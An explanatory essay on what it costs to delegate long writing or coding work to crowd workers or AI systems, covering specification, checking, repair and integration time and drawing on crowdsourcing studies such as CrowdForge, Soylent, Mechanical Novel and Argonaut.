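# The cost of reviewing and integrating long work delegated to crowds or AI

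## What it costs to hand a long piece of work to someone else

A requester delegates a long piece of work by asking another person or an AI system to produce a report, an article or a large piece of code that the requester would otherwise write. The requester remains responsible for the final result. Delegation spares the requester most of the writing, but adds the work of explaining the task, reading what comes back, correcting it and fitting it into the larger project. It saves time only when this added work takes less time than the writing it replaces.

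The word "requester" comes from crowd platforms, online marketplaces where people post small paid jobs for strangers. The best known was Mechanical Turk, which Amazon ran from 2005 until September 30, 2026. Workers typically earned a few cents per task, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), which lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the firms that now recruit such workers. As Pew Research Center described the process, a requester wrote directions, set a reward and stated which workers qualified. A worker accepted the job and sent back a result, and the requester paid after approving it. On top of the worker's reward, Amazon charged the requester a 20% fee, plus another 20% if ten or more workers did the same task, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* page.

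Amazon built the platform around the microtask, a piece of work small enough to do in minutes with little context, such as naming the colour of a car in a photo. A macrotask is a longer piece of work that the requester gives whole to one worker because it is hard to divide. *Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015) used the term for jobs that need a lot of context and may take many hours. *Macrotask Crowdsourcing* (Khan, Papangelis and colleagues, 2019) also applies it to complex work that experts can divide, such as correcting a document.

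AI systems now accept macrotasks too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, a product that takes a goal, works on it for hours if necessary and returns documents, slides or spreadsheets, while the user answers questions, changes direction and approves important actions. OpenAI calls the result "finished work". Its later product page, *ChatGPT Work*, also suggests developing a first draft with the system and building on it with a team. "Draft" is the safer word, since the requester cannot know whether the work is finished until someone has read it.

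### The costs and their sum

The requester first spends time describing the task and supplying context (specifying time, P). On Mechanical Turk, this meant writing directions for a stranger. With an AI system, it means stating the goal, attaching the right files and templates, and answering questions as they come up.

The next stage is waiting (L), which takes up the requester's time only if they have nothing else to do. They may lose no time during the two days a crowd needs, yet lose ten minutes watching an AI system finish a ten-minute task. The requester also pays at this stage if they use a crowd worker, who requires a reward and a fee. ChatGPT Work instead uses part of a plan's usage allowance, which more complex tasks may use up faster. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, keeps money and minutes in separate columns because the exchange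 rate between them depends on the workplace.

Checking time (V) is the time spent reading and testing a draft to find its defects. Lijo defines a defect as anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or an invented citation. The requester spends checking time on good drafts as well as bad ones, because they can't tell them apart without checking.

Repair time (R), the time spent correcting or redoing a defective draft, arises only when a draft has a defect and the check finds it. If q is the share of drafts with a defect (the draft error rate) and s is the share of those in which the check finds the defect, the average repair time per draft is q × s × R. For example, if three drafts in ten are defective, the requester catches nine in ten of those, and a repair takes 20 minutes, repair averages 0.3 × 0.9 × 20 = 5.4 minutes per draft, although any single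 draft takes either no repair time or the full 20 minutes.

Integration time (I) is the time spent making separately produced parts fit together or fit an existing whole. For example, two chapters by different writers may use the same term in different senses, and new code has to work with the code around it. A one-page memo that stands alone may need no integration.

Put together, the requester's time on a delegated task is, on average:

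T = P + L + V + q·s·R + I

Lijo's sum ends with the repair term, and the integration term extends it to work that has to fit with other work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) similarly defines the cost of delegation as the cost of verification plus the cost of redoing the task when the worker detects an error.

Unaided time, H, is the time the requester would need to do the whole task alone. Gross saving is H minus any time lost in waiting. Net saving, H − T, also subtracts the time spent on specifying, checking, repair and integration. Delegation saves the requester time when H is larger than T, and the studies that Lijo collects include both gains and losses.

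Many published claims are unclear about which of the two savings they report. For instance, OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work helped its finance teams cut the month-end close and forecasting from days to hours, partly by verifying the results. OpenAI does not separate out the hours that staff still spent writing requests and checking what came back.

One cost arrives after the requester's clock has stopped. An escaped defect is an error still present when the requester hands the work over for use. Call the later cost of dealing with it c. It often falls on somebody else. If repairs are sound and integration adds no new errors, a share q × (1 − s) of delegated pieces goes out with a defect. The requester's own unaided work has errors in it too, so only the difference counts against delegation. With u for the share of unaided pieces that go out with a defect, the saving after later costs is:

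H − T − (q·(1 − s) − u)·c

If the delegated pieces are released with fewer errors than the requester's own would have had, the bracket in the last term is negative and delegation saves more.

### A brief on three companies

Lijo illustrates the difference between elapsed time and time saved with a thought experiment that uses invented times. Two analysts each have to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which takes 90 minutes by hand. Both get the same draft from the same AI model. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures, and finishes after 34 minutes. The other only reads the draft, is satisfied, and finishes after 6 minutes.

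Counting only time, the careful analyst saved 56 minutes and the quick one saved 84. Lijo does not break down the careful analyst's 34 minutes. If both analysts spent the same 6 minutes requesting, waiting for and reading the draft, the careful one spent the other 28 checking figures against filings and correcting two of the figures.

The quick analyst's only advantage is those 28 minutes, and the brief still contains two wrong figures. Lijo describes the minutes as borrowed, with the amount of time owed depending on who finds the errors. If a colleague uses one of the wrong revenue figures in a forecast and the forecast looks odd, the colleague has to trace the problem back to the brief, look up the right number, redo the forecast and tell everyone who received the old one. If the two errors together take up more than 28 minutes of people's time, the unchecked brief was slower than the checked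 one. If they take up more than 84 minutes, it was slower than writing the brief by hand, provided the handwritten brief would have been correct. If nobody ever finds the errors, there may be no lost time to count, but someone may have made a decision based on wrong numbers.

The 6 minutes could still be a real saving. If the draft had been correct, the quick analyst would have lost nothing by trusting it, while the careful analyst would have spent nearly as long checking it and found nothing to fix. But the quick analyst had no way of knowing whether it was correct. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often drafts are wrong and how much harm a missed defect does, and timing the analysts doesn't measure either.

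### Why length makes checking harder

A requester who wants labels for images can get reliable answers with almost no reading by paying several workers to label each image and comparing their answers. In Amazon's example, a project to categorise 10,000 images becomes 10,000 microtasks. If two of three workers say that a car is red, the label is "red", and a program can do the counting. At a reward of five cents and the 20% fee, three answers for each of the 10,000 images would have cost $1,800 and taken hardly any of the requester's time.

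This method needs answers that can match, and answers to even a slightly richer task don't match exactly. *Optimizing Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2016) discusses workers who draw a box around an object in a picture, and describes such answers as coming from a potentially unbounded set. Two careful workers will draw boxes a few pixels apart. A program can average the two boxes, but it cannot average two reports.

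Haas and colleagues ran into the problem when their workers turned restaurant menus into structured data. The job took one to two weeks to learn, and a difficult menu could take hours. Two workers could both get a menu right and still differ in punctuation, capital letters or a missing article, so a program that looked for identical answers would have reported a disagreement. Software compares meanings better now than it did in 2015, but three analysts who write the same brief will differ in wording, order and emphasis, and all three briefs may be good. Voting can still settle a single fact in them, such as a company's net income for the quarter, but it can't settle whether a brief as a whole is sound, so the requester has to read all three.

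Errors in a long draft are also sparse. The brief in Lijo's later example has nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin for each of the three companies. If two are wrong, nothing on the page marks which two. The errors Lijo considers include a figure from an earlier period, a year-to-date total in place of the quarter's, and a number that belongs to one of the other companies. Because these are real numbers from filings, a reader who checks only whether the brief sounds plausible will miss them. Catching them requires opening the filing. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI tools in regulated firms, makes the general point that a reviewer has no basis for checking less than everything when a tool gives no signal of its confidence. Checking time therefore grows with the length of the draft, even when the number of errors does not.

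The parts of a long text depend on one another, so one error can cause others. In a brief comparing three companies, a wrong revenue figure can also make the operating margin, the ranking of the companies and any advice based on that ranking wrong. By contrast, one wrong label in a batch of 10,000 images does not affect the other labels. A requester who finds the wrong revenue figure has to check everything that depends on it, which makes the repair take longer. Other defects are visible only when sections are read together. Two sections can each be correct but contradict each other because one uses calendar years and the other uses financial years, and a reviewer who reads only one of them will find nothing wrong.

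Cutting the work into microtasks does not remove this dependence. Khan and colleagues give the examples of writing a story or a news article, which yields meaningless results when split into pieces because the writer has to keep the whole in view. The menus had a milder version of this problem, because a price could belong to a whole section rather than a single dish, and a worker who saw only the dish would have missed it. If a requester does divide such work, somebody has to restore the connections afterwards, and the time spent doing so is integration time.

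### Human work has reviewers too

Not all of this checking is due to using an AI system or a crowd, because organisations also check work that people do by hand. Haas and colleagues had workers they trusted more review the output of entry-level workers up to twice. An analyst who writes a brief alone may reread it, and a colleague may read it again before it goes to a client, though some errors still get through.

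The fair comparison is between two whole workflows, each a fixed sequence of steps that the work passes through. Lijo times both from when the worker receives the task to when the worker hands over the result. An independent auditor then checks both sets of finished work for remaining defects, without knowing which workflow produced which.

Suppose a colleague at a firm spends 15 minutes reviewing every brief, whoever wrote it. The handwritten brief then takes 105 minutes in total and the checked AI brief takes 49, so the saving is still 56 minutes. If the colleague trusts AI drafts less and spends 30 minutes on each of them, the AI brief takes 64 minutes and the saving falls to 41, although the analyst's own time on it is still 34 minutes.

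## Dividing a document among writers and combining the parts

The one-page brief on three companies had a single writer, so there were no parts to combine. A requester who divides a longer document among several people can have all the parts written at once, and can hire workers who would turn down the whole job. Most workers on Mechanical Turk refused long, complex tasks because the pay was so low, according to *Crowd workers are not online Shakespeares* (2011), a Carnegie Mellon University news release. But somebody has to choose the parts, tell each writer enough about the others, and combine the results into one document. Several research teams tried giving these jobs to the crowd too.

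### An encyclopedia article in 36 pieces

The Carnegie Mellon release describes CrowdForge, a system Aniket Kittur, Boris Smus and Robert Kraut built to produce articles using workers who never spoke to one another. The researchers took the idea from MapReduce, a framework Google used to split a computation among many machines and combine the results.

CrowdForge splits the writing of an article into three stages. In the partition stage, several workers each write an outline, and other workers vote for the best one or combine the best parts into a master outline. In the map stage, workers collect facts for each topic in the outline, one fact per task. In the reduce stage, workers each turn the facts on one topic into a paragraph, and a worker then puts the paragraphs in order.

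Kittur's team used this method to produce five articles about New York City. On average, an article took 36 small tasks, cost $3.26 and was 658 words long. The team also paid eight people $3.05 each to write a short article alone on the same subjects, and those averaged 393 words. Fifteen people rated the group-written articles above the single-author ones and about level with the Simple English Wikipedia entries. The gap between the best and worst articles was also smaller for the group-written ones.

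The results are good, but the test was small. The group-written articles were two-thirds longer, which may have helped their ratings, and quality ratings don't show whether the facts are right. The group's articles cost slightly more each but less per word, at about 50 cents per hundred words compared with 78 cents. Kittur said the experiment showed that crowds could do creative work, not that they would make articles cheaper.

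The $3.26 also leaves out the time of the people who designed the tasks. *Mechanical Novel* (Kim, Sterman and colleagues, 2017) describes workflow design as slow and expensive, because an expert has to define the problem and then test one version after another. The requester does this work once per kind of document. If the design takes D minutes and the requester reuses the workflow for n documents, it adds D/n minutes of specifying time to each document, on top of the time for that document's own instructions. For example, 20 hours of design (an invented figure) would add 20 hours to a single report, four hours to each article in a batch of five, and 2.4 minutes to each article in a batch of 500.

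The comparison to MapReduce is also flawed because the paragraphs of an article depend on one another, as the figures in the three-company brief did. In MapReduce, when one machine fails, another can redo its share without affecting the rest.

### Letting the workers make the plan

CrowdForge's designers still set the high-level division of the work. Turkomatic, which Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann presented in 2012, let workers help decide how to divide the task. Workers could not do this reliably alone. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, an expert had to intervene to keep the plan from drifting from its goal.

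Suppose a requester wants a city guide for families with small children, and the first worker divides it into hotels, restaurants, museums and nightlife. The worker who receives "nightlife" sees a reasonable job and may do it well. Only someone who has both the original request and the plan can spot the mistake. The requester can fix the plan in a minute by checking it straight away, but a day later they may already have paid for an unwanted section.

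A requester who leaves the planning to workers writes fewer instructions but has to keep checking their progress, which makes the waiting time less useful for other work.

Kim and colleagues found a different problem in an early version of their own system for writing fiction. Workers brainstormed and voted on an outline, and later workers followed it so closely that the stories barely developed. The researchers suspect that workers avoided making changes because the requester could reject unwelcome ones. However good the outline is, the requester also has to explain how much freedom workers have to depart from it.

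### Colleagues who already know the subject

Crowd workers know little about a project beyond the task instructions. In *Supporting Collaborative Writing with Microtasks* (2016), Teevan, Iqbal and von Veh tested whether microtasks would work better for people who already knew the project. They recruited 19 Microsoft employees in six groups, most of which had an existing project, and asked each group to write a report that mattered to its work.

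Their program, MicroWriter, gives people three kinds of microtask:

1. Generating ideas. Each person types in points for the report, one or two sentences at a time. This took about 15 minutes and produced between 21 and 89 ideas per group.
2. Labelling. Each person gives ideas short labels, the group merges labels that mean the same thing, and each person then ticks the merged labels that fit each idea.
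3. Writing. Each person receives a few ideas that share a label and turns them into a paragraph, without having to consider the rest of the report.

The program does some of the integration itself. It starts with the label that has the fewest ideas and removes each idea from the pool once somebody has written about it, so that the same point doesn't appear twice. It then puts the paragraphs with the most popular labels first, on the assumption that these cover the main points.

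In MicroWriter, a document's structure comes from the labels participants give their ideas, so nobody writes an outline. Participants have to agree on the labels, and ten of the 14 who answered a survey disliked merging them. Only two disliked generating ideas, and one disliked writing paragraphs. Participants sometimes meant different things by the same label. The merging screen showed the labels without the ideas they described, and some people could no longer tell what their own labels meant.

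Teevan and colleagues designed each microtask to require very little context, but participants kept asking for more. Groups that had talked more while generating ideas needed less clarification when labeling them. Larger groups had a harder time merging, perhaps because they had more ideas and labels to get through. Timing only how fast people write paragraphs would miss this extra work created by dividing the task.

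MicroWriter also locks the outline once writing begins, because changing the structure would invalidate paragraphs people had already written. A lone author who realizes halfway through that two sections belong together can still join them.

The six reports averaged 724 words. Seven of the 14 respondents agreed that their report was a useful starting point, and none disagreed. The reports still needed some reordering and smoothing, which users had to do outside the program. Teevan and colleagues, who had designed MicroWriter and knew the subject well, also had to edit its output when they used it for the discussion section of their own paper. They began with 61 ideas and got 20 paragraphs totalling 1,698 words. They then tightened the text, added references, made the terminology consistent and merged related paragraphs.

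The study doesn't show whether any of this saved time, because it did not compare MicroWriter with an ordinary word processor. Topics and groups varied too much for a fair test. The sessions lasted about 90 minutes, so the 19 participants spent roughly 28 hours between them. Their reports came to about 4,300 words, or around 150 words per person-hour. Part of that time went on deciding what to say, which a lone author has to do too. Thirteen of the 14 respondents also felt that they had contributed, and a team may want that for its own sake. But a requester who only wants the text probably has reason to hesitate before gathering three colleagues to write it. One participant said that normally one member of the team would write a full draft and the others would edit it by email.

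### An article that no worker sees whole

In most collaborative writing, somebody keeps the whole document in mind. *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016) treats this as a bottleneck, because projects from Wikipedia to teams of hired experts end up depending on the few people who do this. Kittur, Nathan Hahn, Joseph Chang and Ji Eun Kim wanted to see whether software could take over this role while each worker saw only a fragment.

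Their system, also called the Knowledge Accelerator, answered practical questions, such as how to unclog a bathtub drain or get more tomatoes from a plant. Workers found good sources on the web, extracted the useful passages, grouped them by topic and chose pictures. Each task paid $1 for five to ten minutes of work, according to *Crowd-augmented cognition* (2016), a release from the US National Science Foundation. The software then had to combine the pieces into an article that read as if it had one author.

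The Knowledge Accelerator did this partly by putting off the outline. CrowdForge's workers wrote an outline first and then collected facts to fill it, whereas the Knowledge Accelerator collected the material first, built the structure from it, and handed out new assignments as the topic became clearer (Spice, 2016, *Big Thinking in Small Pieces*). Kittur argued that people can't sensibly choose a structure for a subject they haven't researched. A worker who outlines an article on blocked drains before reading about them may give a whole section to something that barely matters and leave out the most common cause.

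But building a structure from the material creates another difficulty. A worker who has seen ten passages about drains can't know whether plungers deserve a section, because that depends on the hundreds of passages they haven't seen. Chang, Kittur and Hahn's *Alloy* describes the team's solution, a clustering method. Workers looked through the collection, identified meaningful categories and supplied examples of each. A machine-learning program used the examples to sort the rest of the passages, and people dealt with the ones the program couldn't place. Earlier methods were expensive because they needed a human judgement on every item.

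In *Crowdlines*, Luther, Hahn and colleagues had workers combine information from several sources into outlines. Workers who saw more context and had less structure imposed on them worked faster and produced better outlines. At least in outlining, reading the extra material apparently saved more time than it took.

The researchers tried the Knowledge Accelerator on 11 questions. Spice reports that paid reviewers rated its articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, including the top five Google results. Travel was the exception, and Kittur said this was probably because travel is so commercially important on the internet. An article cost about $100 to produce.

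At the stated rate, $100 buys 8 to 17 hours of crowd work, which is a lot for an article about a drain. Kittur said the price might fall substantially if the system could present its findings as a list instead of a coherent article. If he was right, a large share of the money went toward making the parts read as a whole. CrowdForge's articles had cost about a thirtieth as much, but they were short encyclopedia entries and its tasks paid cents rather than a dollar, so coherence can't explain the whole difference.

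The ratings also deserve some caution, because a reviewer can find an article on drains clear, complete and useful without having tried its advice. Chen (2020), in a student commentary also titled *The Knowledge Accelerator*, doubts that the system can ensure the quality of the final answer when workers vote on a text and then edit it without any reviewers. No test supports that doubt, but if no worker has read the whole article, the requester is the first person to do so and has to check all of it.

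### Stories that workers could revise

The sections of an article on drains are fairly independent, so the one on plungers can be good even if the one on chemicals is bad. In a story, changing the ending may require changes to the beginning, which may then require changes to the middle. Kim and colleagues built Mechanical Novel to see whether a crowd could handle these dependencies.

Workers first wrote a draft of six scenes, one after another. For each scene, five workers proposed a version and others voted for the best. The system then repeated a cycle of reflection and revision:

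1. Workers read the whole story and wrote what they liked, what they wished were different, and a concrete "what if" suggestion.
2. Other workers voted, and the winning suggestion became the goal for that round.
3. Ten workers marked the scenes that would have to change to reach the goal, and proposed a change for each. The system opened a scene for editing if at least four of them had marked it.
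4. Workers chose the best proposal for each open scene, rewrote the scenes in order, and voted on the new versions.

Workers in a control group started from the same drafts and also voted on which scenes to edit and then edited them, but they never set a shared goal. After five rounds of editing on each of five stories, 215 readers compared the two versions. They preferred Mechanical Novel's by 133 votes to 82, and more than two-thirds thought it had the more complete plot. The control stories had fewer spelling and grammar mistakes.

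A separate test shows where the difference came from. The researchers planted one known fault in each of several copies of a story and counted votes for the faulty scenes. When the fault was an abrupt ending, 61% of the Mechanical Novel votes identified the right scenes, against 30% in the control group. With typos, the figures were 9% and 50%. Workers who had just discussed the whole story looked for problems at that level and apparently stopped noticing the spelling. Finding a fault also didn't always lead to fixing it. When the fault was a set of unnecessary characters, 70% of the votes identified the right scenes, but none of the four edits that followed solved the problem.

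Mechanical Novel did not make the stories reliably coherent. Readers gave it 115 votes for coherence against 98 for the control, a difference small enough to be chance. One finished story, about a girl called Kaley and her toy elephant, has passages that make sense alone but contradict each other. The opening says that Kaley's mother died when she was a baby, but a few paragraphs later her mother gives her peanuts to lure the missing elephant back. The elephant then appears in Kaley's bed, yet in the next paragraph she is out on the road calling for it. A worker on another story complained that whoever wrote the previous paragraph didn't seem to know much about hot air balloons.

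A document with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts that could contradict each other. Six scenes make 15 pairs, and a report with 30 sections has 435. An editor doesn't need to check every pair, because the sections in most of them are unrelated, but the number helps explain why the work of integration can grow faster than the document.

Each story took more than 11 days on average and involved about 225 workers. Every task paid 85 cents, so each story cost at least $190 in pay, for texts that averaged about 1,000 words under Mechanical Novel and 620 in the control group. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on short texts, because each worker has to read the whole story before suggesting a goal. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word story takes four minutes to read, but a 10,000-word report would take 40, and the requester would have to pay every worker who critiqued it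 for that time.

### Whether a fixed workflow is the problem

One explanation for these difficulties is that the systems settle too much in advance. Bernstein (2017), who also worked on Mechanical Novel, argues that workflows limit crowds to goals so predictable that a designer can define every step beforehand. In open-ended work, however, people find out what they need to do by doing some of it. He cites Yochai Benkler's observation that the size of a project matters less to peer production than how well it divides into modules, how small those modules are, and how much it costs to integrate them.

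This applies to skilled workers as well as people earning cents on Mechanical Turk. Bernstein had earlier worked with Daniela Retelny and others on "flash teams", which link the tasks of hired experts in a sequence so that one person's output becomes the next person's input. If a designer on such a team discovers that the original idea won't work, their expertise doesn't help much unless the team can change the sequence. Bernstein therefore proposes structuring crowds like organisations, which can reorganise themselves, rather than like algorithms.

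Turkomatic and Mechanical Novel offer a partial reply, since their workflows include steps in which workers decide what to do next. In Turkomatic, workers helped divide the task, and in Mechanical Novel, they chose the goal of each round. Mechanical Novel's better plots suggest that this freedom helped. But its rounds and votes followed a fixed order, and nobody could pause the process to ask whether Kaley's mother was dead. Turkomatic allowed workers to do more planning but needed an expert to monitor it.

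When an organisation can change its plans, its members have to tell each other about the changes, and somebody has to settle disagreements. *The Knowledge Accelerator* counts flash teams among the systems that depend on a few people to maintain the big picture. For an encyclopedia entry with an obvious structure, a fixed workflow is probably good enough and much easier to repeat. For a report whose main finding might change its structure, I expect a capable coordinator to be worth the time, but none of these experiments measured this directly.

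### When an AI model writes the parts

A program can run CrowdForge's stages with a language model in place of the workers. One call to the model produces an outline, further calls gather facts and write a paragraph on each topic, and a last call joins the paragraphs. Developers were building such chains by 2023. A chain avoids paying workers and waiting days for their work, but each call still uses only the text the program passes to it. If the call that writes section four doesn't receive section two, the two sections can disagree, just as sections written by separate workers can.

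Giving one model the whole document should reduce several of the problems described above. The model can use the same terms throughout, remove repeated points and write transitions that fit what comes before them. Nobody has to summarise one writer's work for another. Late structural changes also become easier. MicroWriter locked its outline to protect paragraphs that people had spent time on, whereas a requester can ask a model to merge two sections and rewrite everything around them without wasting a colleague's work.

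A model that has the whole text may still miss some contradictions, as Mechanical Novel's workers did after reading a whole story. A consistent text can also be wrong. Suppose a report gives a company's revenue as $40 million in one section and $46 million in another. A model told to make the report consistent may change the correct figure to match the wrong one, which would also remove the contradiction that could have alerted the requester to the error.

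Some context also lies outside the document. The requester may know that the board rejected a similar proposal last year, or that a client uses "customer" and "account" to mean different things. A model can't use this information unless the requester supplies it or it is in a file the model can read. A single model could produce the family guide with a nightlife section as easily as a crowd could.

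Revision by a model can also add to checking time. Mechanical Novel allowed revisions only to scenes that workers had marked, so anyone reviewing a round knew where to look. A model that revises a whole report may change sentences the requester has already checked. Software can list the changes, but the requester still has to read them and decide whether each one affects the meaning.

Splitting a job among several AI agents brings back much of the problem of splitting it among a crowd. In code, for example, one agent may rename a function while another, working from the old version, adds a call using the old name. If the two changes are in different files, the merge software may report no conflict, and the program then breaks when it reaches the new call. A good test will catch this. Two agents writing sections of a report can make the same sort of mistake if one changes a definition while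 the other keeps using the old one, and there is usually no test to catch it.

Whether dividing a report is worthwhile depends partly on what the requester does while waiting. Suppose one agent would need 60 minutes to write the report, while four agents would finish their parts in 15 minutes but leave the requester with 20 minutes of reconciling. With four agents, the report is ready after 35 minutes instead of 60. But if the requester would have spent the hour on other work, waiting for the single agent would not have taken any of their working time, whereas using four agents takes 20 minutes of it.

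## Review by crowd workers and paid managers

A requester who doesn't want to check every part of a delegated document can pay other people to check it first. CrowdForge and the Knowledge Accelerator used votes to choose between versions of a text. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) also counted the errors that got past the voters in their system, Soylent. This Microsoft Word add-in sent a writer's text to Mechanical Turk, where workers shortened it, proofread it or followed an instruction the writer had typed.

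After running 2,256 tasks with 8,809 workers, the team offered a rule of thumb that about 30% of results from open-ended tasks are poor. The definition of poor varied. In their tests, 29% of suggested shortenings and 45% of suggested corrections were ungrammatical, and 29% of the results from writers' own instructions had some mistake. So a draft error rate (q) of 0.3 is a reasonable, perhaps slightly optimistic, guess for small edits. It is not a good guide to the error rate of a whole report from one worker, which has many more places to go wrong.

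The poor results came partly from workers who did too little, whom Bernstein's team called Lazy Turkers. One was asked to proofread an error-filled paragraph from a school essay on *Of Mice and Men* and corrected only the spelling of "comradeship". Other workers, the Eager Beavers, did too much. Asked to reword one phrase, one of them replaced a single adjective with ten in a row, which ruined the sentence. The requester still has to find nearly all the original errors after lazy work, and has to fix new ones after eager work. Some workers also introduced errors by accident. One changed the essay to describe the novel as a movie, which no spelling or grammar checker would flag.

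### Find, fix, verify

Soylent's answer was a workflow called Find-Fix-Verify, which gives each job to different people. For shortening, it works like this:

1. Find. Ten workers read a paragraph, and each marks at least one phrase or sentence that could be shorter. A passage goes forward if at least 20% of the workers mark it, which means two out of ten.
2. Fix. Five workers see the passage highlighted and rewrite it. They can read the whole paragraph but can edit only the text around the passage. They also vote on whether to delete it altogether.
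3. Verify. Five new workers compare the rewrites and mark the ones that have bad spelling, grammar or style, or that change the meaning. A majority vote removes a rewrite.

If workers are slow to sign up, the program can go ahead with six people in the first stage and three in each of the others. Proofreading follows the same stages, except that the voters choose the best correction.

A lazy worker who had to both find and fix an error would pick the easiest one, so Soylent has other people choose which errors that worker fixes. Separating finding from fixing also lets the program identify which rewrites address the same problem. If five people each edited a whole paragraph, someone would have to match up their edits afterwards.

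The 20% threshold is good at catching obvious problems but bad at catching subtle ones. If each of the ten workers independently has a 30% chance of marking a flaw, at least two will mark it about 85% of the time, which sends it to the next stage. If the chance is only 10%, this happens about 26% of the time. A lower threshold would send more subtle flaws to the next stage, but also every stray mark from a careless worker.

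The average paragraph had two passages to shorten, so a full run takes 10 finding tasks, 10 rewriting tasks and 10 voting tasks, or 30 in all. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a paragraph would cost 30 cents at a penny per task, which also implies 30 tasks. They list higher worker totals for their test texts, at 38 to 63 per paragraph, but 30 is probably the better figure because those totals are hard to reconcile with the payments. The totals average 52 workers per paragraph, who would have cost at least $2.08 at the lowest rate of four cents, but the average paragraph cost $1.41.

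### What the votes cost and missed

The team tested Soylent's shortening on five texts totaling 24 paragraphs, and it cut them to between 78% and 90% of their original length. They tested its proofreading on five shorter texts in which they had already found 49 errors.

| | Shortening | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay per paragraph | $1.41 | $3.40 |
| Median waiting time, summed over the stages | 18.5 minutes | About 18 minutes |
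| Median working time, summed over the stages | 118 seconds | 2.8 minutes |
| Ungrammatical suggestions before the vote | 37 of 126 | 28 of 62 |
| Errors left after the vote | 18 of the 92 surviving suggestions | 20 of the 49 original errors |

Of the $1.41, 55 cents went on finding passages, 48 cents on rewriting them and 38 cents on voting.

The times in the table follow one typical worker through each stage, but a stage isn't over until several workers have finished. A shortened paragraph therefore took between 44 and 84 minutes to come back for four of the texts, and between two and eight hours for a highly technical one. The 118 seconds also leaves out most of the labour. If a typical task took about 40 seconds, 30 tasks add up to 20 minutes of work on an average paragraph of 87 words.

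Voters caught 19 of the 37 ungrammatical shortenings but also rejected 15 good ones, which reduced the share of bad suggestions from 29% to 20%. Word's grammar checker caught some of the errors that voters missed, but both missed 13 of the 37.

Voting worked better in proofreading than in shortening. Although nearly half of the suggested corrections were ungrammatical, Soylent fixed 29 of the 33 errors its workers had found. One likely reason is that these voters needed to recognise only one good sentence, whereas the voters who screened shortenings had to notice every bad one. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that workers are much better at verifying than at writing, but the shortening results support this only weakly.

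Nobody had found most of the errors left after proofreading. In one text, the workers didn't know what a GUI (graphical user interface) was, so they couldn't tell that the writer meant "GUIs". But the crowd did catch a wrong verb form that eight authors, six reviewers and Word had missed in the Soylent paper itself.

Some errors appeared only when the program combined the edits. In the technical text, one worker cut a parenthesis and another cut the main phrase it belonged to. Each cut made sense on its own, and the voters judged each passage separately, so the requester was the first person to see the cuts together.

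The test also counted only grammatical errors in the shortened text, so it doesn't show how often a cut changed the meaning. In *How We Write with Crowds* (Feldman and McInnis, 2020), a survey of 24 crowd-writing systems, one researcher recalls writing a sentence against drilling in Alaska and asking workers to expand it. They returned text strongly in favour of drilling. A voter who saw only that text could have approved it as clear and grammatical.

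Bernstein and colleagues asked five students and five office staff to write requests for jobs such as changing a story to the present tense. Crowd workers understood the request and made an honest attempt 88% of the time, but only 71% of the results were flawless. When a request had two requirements, workers sometimes met only one. For example, some who had to find a picture and show that its licence allowed reuse only found the picture. Others changed every verb in a story except one, a mistake the writer could easily miss too.

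### Why voting fails on long work

Adding voters helps only if each one is more likely than not to recognise the problem. If each of five independent voters has a 70% chance of recognising a bad rewrite, a majority catches it 84% of the time. If the chance is 40%, a majority catches it 32% of the time, and with 21 voters this falls to 17%. Paying for more votes on the Alaska paragraph would not have helped anyone learn what its author believed.

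It is difficult to hold a useful vote on a macrotask. Two good reports won't match, so voters have to read every version and choose the one they prefer. Suppose a report takes four hours to write and 40 minutes to read. Three versions take 12 hours to write, and three voters who each read all of them spend another six hours. The requester pays for 18 hours of work to get one report, and loses whatever was better in the other two.

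Splitting the work into pieces that workers can vote on doesn't necessarily make it cheaper. Haas and colleagues estimated that paying one worker to process a whole menu cost significantly less than paying for the repeated microtasks that would replace that worker.

### Reviewers in a hierarchy

Haas and colleagues therefore paid for one version of each menu and spent the rest of the budget on review. Their system, Argonaut, had run for almost three years by 2015 and had handled over 1.3 million tasks, mostly extracting price lists from the websites of small businesses. About 78% of its roughly 300 workers did the initial work. Another 12% were reviewers, who could edit a list, comment on it or send it back to be redone. The remaining 10% were the best reviewers, who mainly checked other reviewers' work. Argonaut ranked everyone by speed and by the quality of their weaker work, and promoted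 or demoted them based on the ranking.

The company couldn't afford to have every list reviewed twice, so a program called TaskGrader chose which ones to review. It predicted what share of a list's lines a reviewer would change, based on clues such as how long the worker had taken, the number of spelling mistakes, whether any prices looked implausibly high and how the worker had done in the past. The researchers trained it on about 60,000 tasks that reviewers had spot-checked. Clues about the task were more useful than clues about the worker, which is a little surprising, since microtask systems usually try to improve quality by identifying good workers.

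The system also had to keep reviewing some lists at random. If reviewers saw only the lists that TaskGrader predicted would be bad, the next version would learn from an unusually bad sample. A company that reviews 30% of its tasks might use TaskGrader to choose 25% and pick the other 5% at random, then train the next version only on the random 5%.

Haas and colleagues report how many more errors this method caught than a random review of the same number of lists. The last column below converts this into a share of the errors that reviewing every list once would catch, assuming that a random review of 20% of lists catches 20% of those errors.

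| Reviews per 100 lists | Extra errors caught, compared with random review | Approximate share of the errors that one review of every list would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 118% | 44% |
| 40 | 54% | 61% |
| 60 | 35% | 81% |
| 80 | 21% | 97% |
| 100 | 16% | 116% |

The last figure is above 100% because reviewers check some lists a second time instead of checking lists that probably don't need a review. At the smaller budgets, the best results came from giving a second review to about one in seven of the reviewed lists.

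TaskGrader did better than random checks because the errors were unevenly spread across tasks. In 62% of the tasks, reviewers changed less than 2.5% of the lines, so a random check usually landed on a list with almost nothing wrong. Choosing well matters less with a large review budget, because reviewers see most of the bad lists anyway.

"Errors caught" is a count of lines changed, and a change isn't always an improvement. Two of the researchers compared 71 lists before and after a first review that had changed more than 5% of the lines, without knowing which version was which. They judged 51 to be better after review, 13 no different and seven worse. The measure would be even less reliable for a written report, where rewording a good paragraph might change five lines and correcting a wrong revenue figure only one.

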